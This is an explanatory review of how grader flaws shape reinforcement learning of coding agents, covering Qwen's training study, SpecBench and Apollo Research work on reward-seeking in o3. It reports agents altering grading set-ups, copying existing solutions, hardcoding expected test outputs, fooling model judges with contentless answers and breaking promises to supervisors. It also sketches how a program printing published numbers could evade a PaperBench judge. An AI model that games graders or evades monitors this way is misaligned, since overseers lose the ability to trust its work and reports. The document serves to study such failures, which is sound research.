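Formatting checks can improve experts' verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect images of its pages and to write programs that checked for blank pages and cut-off text. This eliminated the stray black squares that had affected more than half of its PDFs, and its success rate with experts rose by five percentage points. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%.

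Rerunning code is the strongest of these checks, but an agent could evade it by writing a program that prints the paper's published numbers. The program would print the same numbers when PaperBench reran it on a fresh machine. The judge might accept them, because when it grades a result leaf, it sees the output and the main script but not the rest of the source code. The main protection is the code leaves, where the judge has to read the program and decide whether it carries out the experiment.

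## Qwen's coding agents: what happens when a grader becomes the training target

Reinforcement learning uses a grader's scores to change the model, while a benchmark only measures it. The model attempts each task many times, the grader gives every attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. If the grader accepts some kind of bad work, the model learns to produce more of it. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2026) describes training coding agents with four different graders and concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve.

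### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose a grader rewards a random 90% of right answers and a random 10% of wrong ones, and only 5% of a model's answers are right at the start. Suppose also that after each round of training, the model's new answers have the same mix of right and wrong as the answers that were just rewarded. Right answers are nine times as likely to be rewarded, so the ratio of right to wrong answers grows ninefold each round.

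Another hypothetical grader looks much better. It accepts all right answers and rejects all ordinary wrong ones, but one trick that does none of the work gets past it 90% of the time. The model uses the trick in 1% of attempts, and its honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. At the start, this grader accepts only about 1.3% of wrong work. But the trick earns a reward three times as often as an honest attempt, so the ratio of tricks to honest attempts triples each round.

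| Round | Wrong share of rewarded work, random errors | Wrong share of rewarded work, one repeatable trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 3% |
| 2 | 19% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 71% |
| 6 | Under 0.01% | 88% |

Real training is more gradual, and the model's honest work would normally improve during it. If honest attempts began to succeed more than 90% of the time, the trick would start to disappear.

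In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed how random grading errors affect a common training method, which compares each attempt with others at the same task. Their equation has the same form as a biological equation for natural selection. The outcome depends on 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate, the same quantity that appears in the correction for a grader's errors. Wrong answers die out if it is positive and take over if it is negative. If it is zero, the model learns nothing. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors, its progress reversed at zero, as predicted.

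For the grader with the blind spot, this quantity starts at about 0.99, which is almost perfect and gives no warning of what follows. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such flaws by planting them in the grader for simple arithmetic tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that one planted flaw left the model with only 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader, and that another stalled it at 64.3%. A flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model gained too little from exploiting it.

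Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of grading error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mainly slow learning, though they can also lower the final result when training time is limited. Errors that the model can find and repeat may halt or ruin its progress, even if they are rare at first. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

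### Rules and model judges on the same maths problems

Mathematics is a good place to compare graders because each problem has a known answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same problems with different graders. One grader used a set of rules to decide whether two answers were equivalent. The answers it accepted were right more than 99% of the time. But on average it rejected 14% of right answers, for example because it didn't match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". It rejected more of the right answers on harder problems and from stronger models.

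The other graders applied the rules first, then passed any rejected answer to a small model judge. Huang and colleagues tried one judge without further training and another version they had trained to recognise correct answers.

| Grader used in training | Best average on six maths benchmarks | Did the model exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% | |
| Rules only | 55.0% | No |
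| Rules, then the untrained judge | 57.3% | No |
| Rules, then the trained judge | 55.6% | Yes, after about 450 steps |

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to which judge to train with. On that set, the trained judge recognised 62% of the right answers that the rules had rejected, compared with 49% for the untrained judge, and its precision was also higher. But during training, the model learned to get rewards from the trained judge with answers that had no mathematical content, and the reward rose sharply while the true quality of the answers fell.

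A judge that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning remained much more reliable during training. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's independent grades throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an answer more opportunities to mislead the judge.

The untrained judge's 2.3-point advantage over the rules might not hold with a stronger model. The judge was easy to fool when the researchers attacked it directly, and they suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover how. But relying on rules alone is also a growing problem. On general science questions, the rules recognised only 47% of right answers, and adding a judge improved results by 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly found that a strong model judge mattered most when answers were hard to check.

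### Qwen's three criteria

The Qwen team compares graders by scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A scalable grader uses few enough resources to grade a whole training run. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intention the grade reflects, so it includes both validity and coverage. A robust grader stays accurate on unusual work and when a model is trained against it, so it is hard to game.

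The team argues that existing graders usually have two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness to what the user wants, and robustness against being fooled. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges scale well and consider more, but a model can learn to fool them. Experts are faithful and robust, but no company could hire enough of them to grade millions of attempts.

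### Tests, with a monitor for shortcuts

For general coding, the team made training tasks from GitHub pull requests, much as SWE-bench does, and rewarded patches that passed the tests. Many tasks had vague instructions or tests that didn't match them. A model judge explored each project, ran commands and decided whether the task was fair. Against human labels, the judge's F1 score was 95% on whether the instructions were clear, but 81% on whether the tests matched them.

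Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. Training on the screened tasks raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses several programming languages, but left scores on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

A proof checker such as Lean can help with this kind of screening. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) changed tests to contradict the task description. A model judge missed 39.8% of the contradictions, while a system that translated the description and the tests into Lean missed 8.1%. But the Lean system was undecided on 34.9% of the tasks, whereas the judge always gave a verdict.

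Even fair tests can't show how an agent arrived at its patch. The Qwen team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked internet access where a task didn't need it. When it reviewed its agents' training runs, it still found several kinds of shortcut, but most no longer helped agents pass. When agents altered the grading set-up, they passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% across all runs, though they may have done this mainly when they were stuck. When they obtained an existing solution, they passed 72.3% of the time. This happened in only 4.3% of runs, but training reinforces any behaviour that passes more often than average.

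The team responded by adding a monitor that read the record of each run and reduced the reward when it found a known shortcut. Periodically during training, a model reviewed recent runs for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added the ones that kept recurring to the monitor's list. The table compares two Qwen-Turbo models, one trained without the monitor and one with it.

| Benchmark | Passed the tests | Passed, but flagged for a shortcut | Passed without a flag |
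|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% → 65.7% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% → 67.2% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% → 50.4% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% → 61.1% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.2% → 60.5% |

The paper's most often quoted result is the fall from 28.57% to 0.56%, but both figures are shares of all attempts, including failures. Among attempts that passed the tests, the flagged share fell from about 42% to 1%. The monitored model passed the tests less often on all three benchmarks (first column, the sum of the other two), so a leaderboard based only on tests would have ranked the worse-behaved model higher.

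The same monitor that shaped the training also counted the shortcuts. A model trained to avoid a monitor's flags may stop taking shortcuts, or it may learn shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognise, and these figures don't show which happened. Having people read a sample of the unflagged passes would have helped to tell.

The monitor clearly changed how the model worked, but its effect on programming ability is much less certain. Unflagged passes rose by 20 points, but the unmonitored model could probably have solved some of its flagged tasks without shortcuts. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, a model that could no longer copy solutions from GitHub still solved about two thirds of the tasks on which it had copied them. If the unmonitored Qwen model could have solved the same share of its flagged tasks properly, it would have solved about 59% of tasks overall without shortcuts, almost the same as the monitored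 model.

### A rubric for web pages

For web pages, the Qwen team first used a judge that read the code, looked at screenshots and scored a checklist averaging 26 items. Its ranking of eight models was close to people's, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but when comparing two pages it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. If a tie counts as a third possible verdict, random guessing would agree with them about a third of the time.

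A judge can be good enough for a leaderboard and still be a poor source of training rewards, because a ranking averages out the judge's mistakes over hundreds of pages, while training relies on the score of each page. An early version of SWE-RM had the same weakness.

When the team trained a model with this kind of judge, the model wrote longer and longer code, which raised its scores without making the pages correspondingly better. The team then built a judge that uses the page in a real browser. A model plans actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a program carries them out. The judge scores what happened, though it still sees the code. With this judge, code length stayed stable and scores on held-out tasks were higher.

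In a separate experiment, the team used the interactive judge to select training examples from groups of four attempts. Training on these examples raised a model's score from 78 to 84 on an internal benchmark graded by people. The team did not do a matching run with examples chosen by the older judge, so the six-point gain shows that selecting examples helped but doesn't compare the two judges. Only the training curves show that the interactive judge was better.

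### Users' reactions

For everyday work, the Qwen team used records of its company's senior engineers working with a coding assistant. Engineers rarely give a score, but their next message often shows whether they are satisfied. A model judge labelled more than 500,000 exchanges. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the messages were negative, only 3.5% positive, and the rest neutral.

The team used users' recorded reactions directly rather than training a model to predict their approval and using its predictions as rewards, because it expected a strong agent to exploit that model's mistakes. Leaving out the work that users had rejected lowered the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Even rejected work seems to contain much worth learning, such as how to find the right file. Giving it slightly less weight instead raised the average to 44.4%.

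The most successful method made approved work more likely and rejected work less likely, and applied ordinary training to the neutral exchanges. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary imitation of all the records. On Aone-bench, a private benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The paper's introduction describes all five benchmarks in this experiment as internal, but three are SWE-bench sets.

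The team calls users the most faithful verifiers and relatively robust ones. Its experiment suggests that their reactions are useful but hardly tests robustness, because the model learned from old conversations and couldn't try out ways of pleasing users during training. Users can also approve of code whose faults they haven't noticed, and in this design a model judge has to interpret what they meant.

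### An agent that inspects whole projects

The hardest tasks require a complete program built from a written description. Different programs can meet the same description, so tests written for one may not work on another. The Qwen team had an agent turn each description into a checklist, test the finished program and give it an overall score.

The inspecting agent often judged code by reading it without running anything, or tested the parts and missed that the whole program wouldn't start. Sometimes it repaired the program before grading it, or explained away failed tests. The team measured the agent's accuracy by how often it picked the best of up to four programs, as ranked by the original project's tests. Revised instructions raised this from 57.9% to 67.4%. Adding still more rules lowered it to 59.6%, perhaps because the model couldn't follow so many at once.

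The team then used the agent to choose examples for training another model, which scored 11.41 on whole-project tasks beforehand.

| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Chosen by the inspecting agent | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All, without the agent | 19,050 | 24.75 |

With equal numbers of examples, choosing them with the agent raised the score by about two points, but training on all the examples raised it further. The two-point gain is uncertain, because differences of this size can come from when training stops. During the run with all the examples, the score fell from 23.14 to 21.15 and then rose to 24.75. The agent only selected examples in advance, so no model trained against its scores for long enough to learn how to exploit them.

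### SpecBench: parts that work and programs that don't

An agent can exploit a test suite without any training if it keeps revising its code until the tests pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this exploitation on 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent can run a visible set of tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. A hidden set checks combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query.

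Agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests whichever model they used. The difference between their visible and hidden scores depended on several things:

| Factor | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Size of the program | Larger programs had wider gaps |
| Strength of the model | Stronger models had narrower gaps, but none closed them |
| More rounds of revision | No reliable reduction, and sometimes an increase |
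| Visible tests that combine features | Mixed: from 35 points to 9 for a database, but 25 points wider for a compiler |

According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. In the main text, the figure is 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it predicts the gap on any particular task poorly.

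One compiler task shows how selection can discard honest work. An agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a program that only stored the expected results of the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure kept it because its visible score was higher.

Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, because an honest programmer of limited ability could produce the same gap. Combinations of features are harder to get right, and weaker models did have wider gaps. *SpecBench* is better evidence that the visible tests covered too little than that the agents were gaming them.

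### Whether training teaches a model to please its grader

A model might stumble on a flaw in a grader, or it might learn to work out what graders reward. The second would be more worrying because it could carry over to graders the model had never encountered. It is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to help the user whenever the most helpful response also scores highest.

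In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model sides with the grader or with users when their preferences differ. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies wrote in the style their documents said the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader. The researchers repeated the test with the developer's leadership and with European law in place of users.

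They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the trend was clear on some sets and weak or uncertain on others. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed much less, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to any stated preference.

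Another test examined the model's honesty by giving it a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
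| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the grader supposedly favored honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer who tested only that case would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for the change. The results come from a single training run, and the versions they tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The results also don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, since it might seek high scores from the grader as a way to achieve something else.

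Training could encourage this habit without anyone rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found in a simplified simulation that a trait spreads if the model already shows it sometimes and it tends to occur alongside rewarded behaviour. Guessing what a grader will reward would often occur alongside high scores, whatever the task.

### Does every fixed grader fail?

The Qwen team concludes that graders must keep changing as models improve. Its experience with the monitor and the web-page judge supports this, as does the mathematics study, in which rules rejected more correct answers from stronger models. But the team never compared its updated monitor with an unchanged one, or trained a series of stronger models against one fixed grader. Its experiments show only that particular graders failed and that their replacements worked better.

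The team also cites Rice's theorem in support, but the theorem doesn't imply that a grader gets worse as models improve. It rules out a perfect checker for every program, and that limit applies equally to code from weak and strong models.

Some graders should stay reliable as models become more capable. A correct proof stays correct however capable its author is, and when Tan's model earned rewards for worthless Dafny programs, the specifications were at fault. An imperfect grader can also do little harm if the model can't exploit its mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, weak unit tests inflated the training reward, but the number of wrong programs the tests accepted didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

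A stronger model is better at finding a grader's flaws, but it gains less from exploiting them if it can do the work honestly. This is why the trick in the first table would disappear once honest attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time, and it may partly explain why stronger models had narrower gaps on *SpecBench*. A trick keeps its advantage on tasks that remain too hard for the model.

Even a grader that hasn't been fooled can stop being useful if every attempt at a task passes. The usual training methods then have no difference in scores to compare, so the model stops learning from that task. Harder tasks can fix this without changing the grader. The team's conclusion is therefore most convincing for graders that must interpret what someone wanted, such as a judge of web pages, and for tests that leave much of the request unchecked.

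To update such a grader, developers first have to notice that it has failed. They can't tell from the training reward, which rises whether or not the grader has failed. Huang and colleagues noticed because they also had GPT-4o mark answers to 1,000 problems at each checkpoint and didn't use its grades in training.
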